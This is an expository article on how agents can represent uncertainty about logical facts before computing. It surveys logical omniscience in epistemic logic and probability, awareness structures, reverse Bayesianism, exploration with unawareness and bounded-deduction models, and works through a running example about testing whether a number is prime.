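# How agents that plan before computing can represent uncertainty about logical facts

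## Uncertainty about logical facts and the decision whether to compute

Logical uncertainty is an agent's uncertainty about a logical fact it has not worked out. A logical fact is a truth that logic or mathematics alone settles, such as whether a given number is prime or what a program outputs. An agent, in the usual decision theory sense, is anything that holds information and chooses between acts, such as a person, a firm or a machine. Agents constantly face logical uncertainty because working something out takes time, and they often have to act, or decide whether the answer is worth computing, before they have it.

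The standard formal models of knowledge and probability leave no room for uncertainty about logical facts. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the founding text of the modern logic of knowledge, Jaakko Hintikka defined knowledge so that every agent knows all the consequences of what it knows. Similarly, probability theory gives every mathematical truth probability 1, whether or not anyone has proved it. The statistician I. J. Good pointed this out in 1950, and Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of personal probability, counted it among that theory's difficulties in 1967. Both models assume what logicians call logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent has nothing to learn from computing, so these models cannot help an agent decide how much to compute.

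### How logical facts differ from facts about the world

Whether 8,051 is prime is a logical fact that most people don't know at first sight but can work out by arithmetic alone. Roughly one in nine whole numbers near 8,000 is prime, so a person who considered only the number's size might start with a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1) of about 0.11 that 8,051 is prime. The number ends in 1, so it isn't divisible by 2 or 5, and its digits add up to 14, so it isn't divisible by 3. About four in ten numbers of this size that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime, so the credence should rise to about 0.42. Trying 7, 11, 13 and so on eventually shows that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and the credence falls to 0. The credence changed only because the person did more arithmetic.

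An agent can resolve uncertainty about logical facts by computing, but not uncertainty about the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire and runs an algorithm the observer knows. She may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and she has not had time to work that out. She has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but she can work out the answer about the digit just by thinking. Practical problems usually involve both kinds of uncertainty, since an agent is unsure how the world is and what follows from that.

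Heads and tails are both consistent with everything the observer knows, so one can describe a coherent world for each. The digit of pi is the same in every coherent world. If it is even, the claim that it is odd contradicts arithmetic, however plausible that claim seems to someone who hasn't calculated it. A model that represents uncertainty as a spread over coherent worlds therefore can't represent uncertainty about the digit.

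*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei, who represents the agent of the standard models, plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would do. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to affect, so she is smaller than it and cannot store a detailed and accurate model of it. An agent in her position can have a complete set of rules and still not know what they imply.

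### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Hintikka's approach starts from possible worlds, each a complete and consistent way things could be. An agent's information rules out some worlds, and the agent knows exactly those statements that are true in every remaining world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who wonders which animals are in a yard she cannot see. There may be a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, which leaves two worlds, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She therefore knows that there is a hen, since both worlds contain one, but not whether there is a dog, since only one world does.

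This is the right result for hens and dogs. But arithmetic holds in all four worlds, so the statement that 8,051 is composite, that is, not prime, is true in all of them, including the two that Zoe considers possible. By the definition she knows it, although she has never thought about the number.

In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) write *K*φ for "the agent knows φ" and *W*′ for the set of worlds that the agent considers possible. They define *K*φ to hold if and only if φ is true at every world in *W*′.

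- Let φ be a tautology, a statement true by its logical form alone. It is true at every world, hence at every world in *W*′, hence *K*φ. The agent knows all tautologies, however long.
- Let the agent know φ and also know that φ implies ψ. Pick any world in *W*′. Both statements are true there, and the world obeys the laws of logic, so ψ is true there as well. This goes for each world in *W*′, so *K*ψ. The agent's knowledge is closed under implication.

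Applying the second result repeatedly takes an agent from the axioms of arithmetic to every theorem that follows from them. One could block the argument by treating "8,051 is prime" as an unanalysed sentence that is true at some worlds and false at others. But arithmetic would then fail at some of those worlds, which is the idea behind the impossible worlds that Hintikka later adopted.

Logical omniscience is a family of properties. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) lists seven, some of them fairly harmless, such as the rule that whoever knows "A and B" knows A and knows B. The strongest is closure under entailment, by which an agent that knows a statement knows everything that follows from it. This property implies the other six.

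Whether assuming logical omniscience matters depends on the use, and Halpern and Pucella give cases from computer science and game theory where it does. Much of modern cryptography relies on adversaries being unable to factor a large composite number, but a logically omniscient adversary would know the factors as soon as it knew the number. A game theorist may want to predict what players will do when an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) is hard to compute, but logically omniscient players would have no difficulty computing it.

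Hintikka recognized this gap in 1962, when he wrote that one may not infer that someone knows *q* from the fact that he knows *p* and that *q* follows, since "the person in question may fail to see that *p* entails *q*". He kept the logic but reinterpreted it as describing which positions are defensible. An agent's position is indefensible, in Hintikka's term, if he claims not to know *q* when an argument that he would accept leads to *q* from things he does know. Jago shows that this defence fails on either reading. If "an argument that he would accept" is taken literally, the account is false, because some sentences are too long for any physical agent to parse, and no argument would lead the agent to accept them. If the phrase just means "a proof", the account is trivial, because it explains why knowledge of *p* should bring knowledge of *q* only by repeating that *q* follows from *p*.

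A more defensible reading is that the logic describes implicit knowledge rather than explicit knowledge. An agent implicitly knows whatever follows from its information, and explicitly knows only what it has grasped. This reading is adequate for many purposes in computer science, but it does not help an agent decide whether to run a computation, because the agent already implicitly knows the result.

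By 1975 Hintikka had recast the problem as a conflict between four claims, which Jago sets out: (1) an agent knows what is true in all the worlds compatible with its knowledge; (2) some agents know a statement without knowing one of its consequences; (3) a sentence is logically true if and only if it is true in every possible world; and (4) every world that is possible for all an agent knows is also logically possible. The four cannot all be true, and the second is plainly right, as anyone who has learned a theorem can confirm. At least one of the others must therefore be false, and the proposed repairs differ largely over which.

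### The same fault in probability

Probability, as usually constructed, can't represent uncertainty about logical facts either, even though it deals in degrees. A total weight of 1 is spread over the possible worlds, and the probability of a statement is the combined weight of the worlds where it is true. Two logically equivalent statements are true in exactly the same worlds, so they get the same probability. A mathematical truth is true in every world, so it gets probability 1, and a mathematical falsehood gets 0.

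This result also follows without any mention of worlds. I. J. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, takes it as an axiom that logically equivalent propositions have equal probability, and any two mathematical truths are equivalent in his sense. Garrabrant and colleagues derive the same conclusion from the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. An agent that obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

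Good acknowledged this consequence of his own theory, using the example of whether the millionth digit of pi is a 7. Nobody had calculated that far, and he thought it natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to put the probability at about 1/10. But that judgement conflicted with his axioms, so he had to reject it. This mattered to him in practice because applied mathematicians and chess players often act on mathematical claims that they consider only very likely. Applied mathematicians, for instance, take a sequence to be close to its limit because its last three terms are close together.

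Good proposed weakening the axiom so that two propositions must have equal probability only once "you" (his name for the reasoner) have seen that they are equivalent. This permits the credence of 1/10, but it also permits 1/2 or 0.99, as long as the reasoner has not yet noticed a conflict with other judgements. Garrabrant and colleagues object that all proposals that suspend a rule of probability until someone proves the relevant implication leave open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found. An agent has to use those earlier probabilities when it decides whether to look for a proof.

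In Savage's 1967 version of the difficulty, a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for that cost, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that the problem is entirely general. It arises wherever an agent's choice depends on what follows from what it already knows.

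### A running example

Suppose someone gives an agent a large whole number *n* and asks whether it is prime. The agent can answer "prime" or "composite", gaining 10 if it is right and losing 10 if it is wrong, or it can pass and gain 1. Before choosing, it can run a test that always gives the correct answer but reduces its payoff by *c*.

The standard rule for such choices is to maximise expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and all the figures here, including *c*, are in units of utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. Good endorsed the rule and held that it allows any theory of probability to serve as a guide to action.

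Let *p* be the agent's credence that *n* is composite. Answering "composite" has expected utility 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, and answering "prime" has expected utility 10 − 20*p*. Passing has higher expected utility than either answer when *p* is between 0.45 and 0.55. If the agent runs the test first, it is certain to answer correctly and get 10, minus the utility lost by running the test. Before subtracting that loss, the test is worth 10 minus the expected utility of the best act without it.

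| Credence that *n* is composite | Best act without the test | Its expected utility | Worth of the test before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | pass | 1 | 9 |
| 0.7 | answer "composite" | 4 | 6 |
| 0.95 | answer "composite" | 9 | 1 |
| 1 (omniscient agent, *n* composite) | answer "composite" | 10 | 0 |

At a credence of 0.5, the agent should run any test that costs less than 9, but at 0.95 it should refuse any test that costs more than 1. The limit of 1 is an average, because the agent gives the test a 95% chance of changing nothing and a 5% chance of turning a loss of 10 into a gain of 10. If the test costs 3, the agent should run it when its credence is between 0.15 and 0.85 and otherwise answer immediately.

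The standard theory puts every agent in the last row. If *n* is composite, the agent it describes already assigns probability 1 to that fact, so the test is worth nothing to it, and neither is any other computation on any other question. But a real agent that took the theory as advice would first have to find out whether its credence should be 0 or 1, so it would have to run the test no matter how much time or computing power that took, which is Savage's complaint.

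The example raises two separate questions. The first is how much to compute. The agent chooses whether to run the test, and in more complex cases it also chooses which of several tests to run and when to give up on one that is taking too long. The second is what to commit to before the result is known. Suppose that, before anyone has tested *n*, a second party offers to pay the agent 10 if *n* turns out composite, provided that the agent will pay 4 if it turns out prime. At a credence of 0.5 the deal has an expected utility of 3, so the agent should want it. Suppose the test then shows that *n* is prime. An agent that decides afresh at this point gains nothing by paying 4, so it keeps its money, and a second party who can foresee this will never make the offer.

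Deals like this are awkward even when they depend on a coin flip. With a coin, though, the theory can at least describe an earlier view in which heads and tails both had some probability and the deal looked good. It has no such view for *n*, because the probability that *n* is composite was always 0 or 1, so the deal was always worth either 10 or −4. Demski and Garrabrant list a general form of this problem as open in the theory of agents. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has an agent follow the policy it judged best before learning anything, and there is no settled way to combine it with uncertainty about logic. The two questions can also conflict. An agent that cannot hold to its earlier judgement may lose the deal by running the test, even when the test costs nothing and running it seems the easy answer to the first question.

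### Five requirements

For an agent to answer both questions, a representation of logical uncertainty must supply more than credences in unproved statements. Logical induction produces such credences, but Garrabrant and colleagues, who developed it, say it is not a method for deciding what to think about. The five requirements below come from the needs of the running example. They are meant for comparing approaches and are not a standard list from the literature.

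1. Usable credences. The agent needs intermediate credences in logical facts that it has not decided, such as the 0.5 and the 0.95 in the table. A bare record that the agent does not know whether *n* is prime would not do, because the test is worth 9 in one of those cases and 1 in the other, and the agent is ignorant in both.

2. Forecasts of results. The agent needs credences about what a computation would return, and these have to hang together with its credence in the fact at issue. If it gives 0.5 to *n* being composite and trusts the test completely, it should also give 0.5 to the test returning "composite". The link matters most for partial computations. Finding that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 8,051 leaves the question open but ought to move the credence, and the agent has to be able to foresee by how much before it does the divisions.

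3. Costs. The agent needs to represent what a computation costs and how long it runs, including its uncertainty about both. Running time is itself a logical fact. Trial division, the method of trying one prime after another, stops at the first step if *n* is even, and for a prime close to 8,051 it takes 24 divisions. Time can carry information about the answer too, since a search for factors that is still going after many steps is evidence that there are none to find.

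4. Cheapness of use. Consulting the representation has to cost less than the computation it is about. One could get flawless credences about *n* by running the test and reporting 0 or 1, and they would be useless for deciding whether to run the test. This requirement limits how well a representation can meet the first two, because checking a credence against everything that bears on it may take more work than settling the question outright. It also bears on Savage's worry about paradox: if deciding whether to think takes thought, the agent may need to decide whether that thought is worth having, and so on without end.

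5. Stability of plans. The agent needs plans that it will still carry out after computing. In the deal over *n*, the plan "pay 4 if it is prime" is worth making only if the agent will in fact pay once it has seen the verdict, at a moment when its credence that *n* is composite has dropped to 0 and refusing would leave it 4 better off.

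## Awareness: limiting which statements the agent can consider

One way to avoid logical omniscience is to keep possible worlds as they are and limit which statements an agent can know. In 1988 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed that an agent must be aware of a statement to know it. Someone who has never come across prime numbers does not know that 8,051 is composite, even though 8,051 is composite in every world she considers possible. The proposal gives up one of Hintikka's four conflicting claims, that an agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds compatible with its knowledge.

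### Explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness

Fagin and Halpern add to the standard model an awareness set *A*(*w*) for each world *w*, which contains the statements the agent can consider there. In Halpern and Pucella's version, *K*φ holds at *w* if and only if φ is true at every world in *W*′ and φ is in *A*(*w*). The first condition alone gives implicit knowledge, and both together give explicit knowledge.

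Because the awareness set can contain any statements, knowledge loses the closure properties it has in the standard model. An agent does not know a tautology that lies outside the set. It can know φ, and know that φ implies ψ, without knowing ψ, because ψ may be missing from the set. For the same reason, it can know "A and B" without knowing A. But as long as the agent considers at least one world possible, everything it knows is true at that world, so its knowledge is consistent. The agent may fail to know some truths of arithmetic, but no awareness set lets it know a false statement of arithmetic, such as that 8,051 is prime.

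What the agent knows then depends on which statements are in the set, and Fagin and Halpern left that choice open. Being aware of a statement might mean being familiar with its concepts, or being able to work out whether it is true, perhaps within a time limit. Adding the parts of every statement to the set restores closure under implication, though adding them seems natural if a program always evaluates a statement's parts along with the statement. An agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, is aware of the implication and hence of its part ψ. Since ψ is also true at every world in *W*′, the agent knows ψ.

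The form common in economics goes further. The agent has a vocabulary of basic propositions and is aware of exactly those statements that use no others. Halpern and Pucella observe that all the standard economic models of unawareness can be understood in this way. The form suits someone who is trying to foresee the results of a military attack and does not think of some possible outcomes. Within its vocabulary, however, the agent is logically omniscient. Once someone has asked it whether *n* is prime, it is aware of that proposition, and the definition then implies that it already knows the answer.

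Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, make a related objection. Two students in a geometry exam have to say whether an angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned all the theorems the proof needs, so both know the answer implicitly. One does not think of the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles, so she gets stuck. But the question has made her aware of the statement that the angle is 30 degrees, so by Fagin and Halpern's definition she knows it explicitly.

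Kubono and Tojo therefore count two worlds as indistinguishable if they differ only in propositions the agent is unaware of, and they let the agent's uncertainty spread across such worlds. The stuck student then cannot rule out a world where the angle has some other size. This works only because their models contain worlds where theorems of geometry fail; if geometry held at every world, she would still know the answer. They set aside the case of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate, because the size of the search, rather than a lack of awareness, limits the player. The size of the search also limits an agent wondering about *n*.

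A modeler can still leave "*n* is prime" out of the set even though the agent understands the words. "Aware" then means something like "able to establish", and the set lists what the agent has worked out. This correctly describes the agent's ignorance from outside, but the agent needs credences to decide what to do about it.

### Probabilities in awareness structures

Halpern and Pucella add probability in the standard way, by distributing it over the worlds in *W*′, without using the awareness set. Their Theorem 4.1 gives a list of laws from which every formula true in all the resulting structures follows. The list includes every valid law of probability, ordinary propositional reasoning, and some rules connecting knowledge with probability, such as the rule that a known statement has a probability above 0. Tautologies still have probability 1, and logically equivalent statements still have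 equal probabilities.

Awareness affects only what the agent knows about these probabilities. It may fail to know that two equivalent statements are equally probable, but they are equally probable all the same, and it can never know that they are not. Halpern and Pucella consider this acceptable if the numbers are objective probabilities. If they are the agent's own credences, it is the original problem again. (Structures with impossible worlds drop most of these laws.)

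Suppose *n* in the running example is prime. Arithmetic holds at every world in *W*′, so *n* is prime at all of them, and the agent's credence that *n* is composite is 0. Its best act is to answer "prime", which has an expected utility of 10. The test is worth 0, and the deal over *n* is worth −4. These figures are the same as the omniscient agent's, although this agent does not explicitly know that *n* is prime.

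Halpern and Pucella discuss almost this case. An outside modeller who knows that *n* is prime can describe Alice's state of mind with a single world, where *n* is prime but Alice is not aware of the statement that it is. If she is aware of the statement that she does not know *n* to be prime, she also knows that statement. They interpret this as Alice knowing that she cannot compute whether *n* is prime. It does not mean that she thinks *n* might be composite, because *n* is prime in the model's only world.

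An agent instructed to ignore the probability of any statement outside its awareness set would pass and take 1. However, it could not calculate the test's value, because that depends on the probability of a statement outside the set.

The definition of ignorance in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) runs into the same difficulty. Under this definition, an agent is ignorant whether φ holds if it does not grasp what φ is about, or if it considers possible both a world where φ is true and a world where φ is false. The paper adapts an example about William III of England, who could consider whether England would avoid a war with France but not whether it would avoid a nuclear war. He is ignorant about the second question because he does not grasp its topic. The agent facing *n* grasps the topic, and if its worlds obey arithmetic, they all agree about *n*, so it is not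 ignorant under this definition.

Awareness sets can differ between worlds, however, so an observer can assign probabilities to what someone else has worked out. In another of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, but doesn't know what algorithm Eve uses. Alice can assign some probability to worlds where Eve is aware of the message's content and the rest to worlds where Eve is not. In the deal over *n*, the second party could likewise represent a credence of 0.3 that the agent has already run the test, but still could not represent an intermediate credence about *n* itself.

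### Possibilities the agent cannot yet describe

Awareness is more useful when the agent has no description of a possibility than when it can ask a question but doesn't know the answer. Columbus could allow for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but he could not have listed finding a new continent as a possible outcome.

Even this is hard to represent with a fixed set of worlds. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, treat both knowledge and unawareness as applying to events, which are sets of worlds. They impose three conditions:

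- If an agent is unaware of an event, it does not know the event, and does not know that it does not know it.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- If an agent is unaware of an event, it is unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose an agent is unaware of an event *E*, and let *U* be the event that it is unaware of *E*. By the third condition the agent is unaware of *U*, so by the first it does not know that it does not know *U*. But by the second condition the agent knows *U* at no world, so "the agent does not know *U*" is true at every world. The agent therefore does not know something that is true at every world. This is impossible in Hintikka's model, so the agent cannot be unaware of anything. Even if one assumes only that an agent knows the consequences of whatever it knows, an agent that is unaware of a single event knows nothing at all, because what is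 true at every world follows from anything. Awareness structures avoid this result because they attach awareness to statements, so an agent can be aware of one statement and unaware of another that is true at exactly the same worlds.

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, proves a related limit. He assumes that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows the consequences of what it knows. He does not assume that it knows whatever is true at every world. The event that contains every world is written Ω. An agent that does not know Ω can never know that it does not, because Ω follows from anything it could know. After a discovery, it can know that it used to be missing something, but not that it is missing something now. Rathke concludes that an agent cannot know whether it knows everything. The theorem is narrower than this conclusion, because an agent in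 his model that does not know Ω knows no events at all, rather than missing only some. For planning, an agent needs only a credence that it is missing something.

An account of such credences must first say how existing credences should change after a discovery. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, take the result of Dekel and colleagues to mean that a theory of choice needs a more general starting point than a fixed set of states. They build states from the acts and consequences that the agent currently recognises, with each state assigning one consequence to each act. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have.

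Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot handle such changes, since it only removes possibilities. Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and that the discovery changes neither its ranking of gambles with known odds nor its preferences between acts that differ only on the old states. From this they derive that the ratios between the old credences stay the same. Suppose three states have credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent discovers a new consequence that creates states to which it assigns a total credence of 0.2. The old credences shrink to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. If the agent later learned that the new states do not obtain, ordinary updating would restore the original credences, hence the name "reverse Bayesianism". When the agent discovers a new act instead, it divides each old state's credence among the states that replace it.

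The theory does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's initial credences either. The comparison is fair, but the weight of the new possibility is the number an agent would most want from such a theory.

The ratio rule also assumes that a discovery gives no information about the old possibilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) drops this assumption by splitting the change into two steps, an expansion of the possibilities followed by ordinary updating. The ratio rule then holds exactly when the second step rules nothing out. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also allow the discovery of a consequence to eliminate states the agent had thought possible. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) similarly separates becoming aware of a statement from learning that it is true. Someone who hears the suggestion "try 83" becomes aware of the statement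 that 83 divides 8,051, and a single division then shows that it is true. But in a model whose worlds obey arithmetic, learning that the statement is true changes nothing, because it had probability 1 from the start.

Karni and Vierø's own states are only assignments of consequences to acts, so they can be arithmetically impossible. Suppose the acts are answering "prime" and answering "composite", and each can win or lose 10. Of the four states, one makes both answers right and one makes both wrong, and a sensible agent gives these no credence. The other two correspond to *n* being prime and *n* being composite, and the agent can give 0.5 to each even though one is logically impossible. The theory can therefore represent uncertainty about *n*, but it doesn't specify what the credences should be or how they should change after a partial search for factors, so the agent has to get them from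 elsewhere.

### Planning for discoveries

*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) points out that the agent in the original theory of reverse Bayesianism has no beliefs about becoming aware of new possibilities. It revises its credences after each surprise but never expects another. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a consequence *x* that stands for "none of the above". In its example, each of two drugs may succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody has yet imagined. This gives nine states, only four of which the agent can fully describe. The agent assigns a credence to the states containing *x* and a utility to *x* itself, which expresses whether the agent fears the unknown or is excited by it.

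They restrict the agent's bets to ones that can always be settled. A promise to deliver "whatever new consequence turns up" makes sense only in states where one does turn up. With this restriction, their axioms yield an expected utility rule that includes *x*. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old drug has a long record without side effects, and the agent's credence that it will succeed is 0.61. For the new drug, the agent's credences are 0.65 in success, 0.25 in failure and 0.10 in *x*. The old drug has an expected utility of 0.61 and the new one 0.65 plus a tenth of the utility of *x*, so the agent should prefer the new drug if the utility of *x* is above −0.4. An agent whose model left out *x* would prefer the new drug whatever that utility was.

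In Karni and Vierø's model, a discovery can lower or raise the agent's credence in further surprises. They note that each newly explored region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up questions that nobody had been able to ask before. The model covers only unknown consequences, and they leave the anticipation of new acts to later work. New acts matter a great deal to an agent deciding whether to think, because thinking is often a search for something better to do.

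*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) models this search. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a standard model of repeated choice in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In their version, the agent starts with only some of the actions and has an extra one, "explore", that may reveal another. They give the example of a mathematician looking for a proof, who may know that a proof would be very valuable without knowing what it is. In chess, exploring means thinking, which wastes time if it finds nothing.

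A function *D*(*j*, *t*) gives the probability that the *t*-th attempt at exploring succeeds when *j* actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. This probability rises with *t* when someone feels for the power button on a phone, because each failure leaves fewer places where the button could be. It stays constant when the trials are random. Halpern and colleagues expect it to fall in a search for a proof, since a mathematician who keeps failing comes to doubt that a proof exists. That reason fits poorly with their definition, which already assumes that *j* actions remain undiscovered. A better reason is that the mathematician tries her most promising ideas first.

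Whether the agent can learn to act near-optimally depends on the sum *D*(1, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + *D*(1, 3) + … If every term is below 1 and the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee a reward close to the best possible, even if the agent knows the number of actions and the reward from the best one. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX can learn to act near-optimally. It assumes that actions it has not tried often enough give the maximum reward, so it favours them, and it explores in each state until the running total of *D*(1, *t*) passes a threshold. The table shows three cases with one state and one undiscovered action, where URMAX is allowed a 5% probability of failure.

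| Probability of success on attempt *t* | Still undiscovered after 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | Attempts before URMAX gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | 44 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 9% | 1% | 121 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | never reaches the threshold |

In the last row, the probability of missing the action after *t* attempts is (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)), which stays above one half. The agent can learn in polynomial time if the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, but learning takes exponential time if the sum grows like the logarithm of that logarithm.

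These results assume that having more undiscovered actions never makes discovery harder. In a longer version of the paper, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) drop this assumption. They let the probability of success be 1/(*t* + *j*) and give the *i*-th action a reward of *i*. An agent with an upper limit on the number of actions can find them all in reasonable time. Without such a limit, an agent can't rule out further actions, no matter how long it searches without success. There might be so many left that failure was likely anyway, and the best of them might give ten times the reward of any it has found.

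Of all the work on awareness, this comes closest to a theory of when to stop thinking, because it includes forecasts of discovery, a penalty for failed attempts and a point at which to give up. But it measures success by the average reward over a long run, and over a long enough run the penalty for exploring has a negligible effect on the average. URMAX does not need to know the rewards for exploring. An agent that will answer one question about *n* and then stop has no long run over which to average the penalty. The agent also has to start with *D*, and the model does not include a credence that there is anything to find. Whether a proof exists is itself a logical fact, and URMAX handles it by searching long enough to find a proof if there is one.

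An agent facing a single decision can use the ordinary expected utility rule to decide whether to explore. Suppose the agent's credence that *n* is composite is 0.5 and that running its test lowers its utility by 3, so that testing and then answering is worth 7. It suspects that another test would lower its utility by only 1, which would raise this value to 9. If one attempt to think of the better test has a 25% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.25 × 2, or 0.5, so the agent should make the attempt if doing so lowers its utility by less than 0.5. Awareness represents the test that the agent has not thought of, but the calculation also needs the credence of 0.5 about *n*, which an awareness structure cannot supply.

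## Bounded deduction: knowing only what a limited procedure has derived

Fagin and Halpern left open which statements belong in an awareness set. In another family of models, an agent knows a statement only if a limited reasoning procedure has derived it. For example, an agent that divides 8,051 by each prime in turn does not know that the number is composite until it reaches 83. These models can also represent how many steps it takes to reach a conclusion.

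### Incomplete rules

Hintikka mentioned, but did not favour, reading his logic as a description of implicit knowledge. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque recount in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (2015) that Hector Levesque took up this reading in 1984 under the name "implicit belief". He proposed a separate logic for explicit beliefs.

Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, explains that logics of this type avoid omniscience by letting a statement and its negation be true or false independently of each other. Since "*p* implies *q*" is short for "not *p*, or *q*", a state where *p* and "not *p*" are both true satisfies the implication even if *q* is not true. An agent can therefore believe *p* and "*p* implies *q*" without believing *q*. But it still believes the conjunction of everything it believes, however long, and its beliefs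 do not depend on how much reasoning it has done.

Kurt Konolige's deduction model of belief, from the 1980s, describes an agent's reasoning directly. The agent has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes exactly what the rules can derive from the base set. The rules may be incomplete, in which case the agent can't derive some consequences of the base set. The model therefore suits an agent that lacks a method for reaching some conclusions. Rasmussen's example is a chess computer that is missing one of the rules of chess. Even with unlimited computing power, it may never find out whether White has a winning strategy.

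The model does not suit an agent that knows how to derive a result but has not had time to do it. If the rules include division, the agent immediately believes every result that repeated division can reach, including the factors of numbers hundreds of digits long. If the rules leave out division, the agent may never find those factors.

An agent whose beliefs are closed under easy inferences still believes every logical consequence of them, by an argument that Rasmussen credits to Bjerring and Jago. Suppose a set of beliefs lacks some consequence of its members, and take any proof of that consequence. The proof must have a first step whose premises are in the set and whose conclusion is not. A single step is an easy inference, so the set is not closed under easy inferences. Rasmussen concludes that a model has to represent the reasoning itself, so that an agent can know the premises now and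 the conclusion only later.

### Knowledge algorithms

In 1994 Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi replaced the rules with an arbitrary algorithm. A knowledge algorithm takes a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent explicitly knows the statement if and only if the answer is "Yes". Halpern and Pucella point out that Konolige's model is a special case, in which the algorithm derives sentences from the base set.

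By this definition an agent could "know" falsehoods, since the algorithm may return "Yes" to anything. Halpern and Pucella therefore define a sound algorithm by comparing its answers with *W*′, the set of worlds that the agent considers possible:

- If it returns "Yes" to φ, then φ is true at every world in *W*′.
- If it returns "No" to φ, then φ is false at one or more worlds in *W*′.
- If it returns "?", nothing follows.

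If the algorithm is sound, the agent implicitly knows everything it explicitly knows. A sound algorithm can return "No" to a statement only if the statement is false at some world. Suppose *n* is composite and every world obeys arithmetic. Then "*n* is composite" is true at every world, so the algorithm can never return "No" to it, even to report that the agent has not established it. It has to return "?" until it finds a factor.

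For example, suppose a trial division algorithm may carry out only five divisions to determine whether 221 is composite. It divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, gets a remainder each time, and returns "?". If it is allowed six divisions, it also divides by 13, finds that 221 = 13 × 17, and returns "composite". Both versions are sound. Klassen and colleagues attribute a similar definition to Rohit Parikh, who in 1987 described a procedure that runs up to a resource bound and then either answers or returns "I don't know". In Parikh's version, a question can also change the stored data, so an agent may learn from a series of well-chosen questions.

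Halpern and Pucella use knowledge algorithms to describe adversaries in cryptography. A standard adversary can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it holds, but cannot otherwise break the encryption. Its knowledge algorithm searches for a way to extract a given message by these operations. The approach works well here because the analyst wants to know what such an adversary can extract. Halpern and Pucella find it less natural for someone who doesn't know whether *n* is prime, because "knows that *n* is prime" would have to mean "knows it by this particular test".

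### Steps and levels of effort

Step logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis presented in 1990, and its successor, active logic, model how an agent's beliefs change over time. Each time step corresponds to one application of an inference rule, so knowing a statement can mean having already derived it. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis used this to formalise the reasoning of a man who concludes that he has no older brother because he would know if he had one.

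Klassen and colleagues think that this may be enough for the brother but is not very flexible. They suggest the man means that a brother's existence would be obvious to him. The absence of a conclusion is informative only if the conclusion would have been easy to reach. Likewise, five failed divisions are strong evidence that 221 is prime, but hardly any evidence that a number with a hundred digits is. Adding time to a logic also doesn't guarantee an escape from omniscience. Klassen and colleagues cite Jago's criticism of a 1995 version of active logic in which the agent believes all tautologies from time 0.

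Ho Ngoc Duc's dynamic logic has an operator for "after some course of reasoning", and his agents can eventually come to know any tautology. The operator doesn't specify which rules the agent used or what resources they required. Rasmussen adds both by writing ⟨*R*⟩^λ φ for "after some application of rule *R*, at cost λ, φ is the case", where λ is a whole number that can be read as time. If an agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then ⟨MP⟩^μ *K*ψ holds, where MP is modus ponens, the rule for deriving ψ from these premises, and μ is its cost. The agent need not know ψ already, but it can come to know it by applying the rule.

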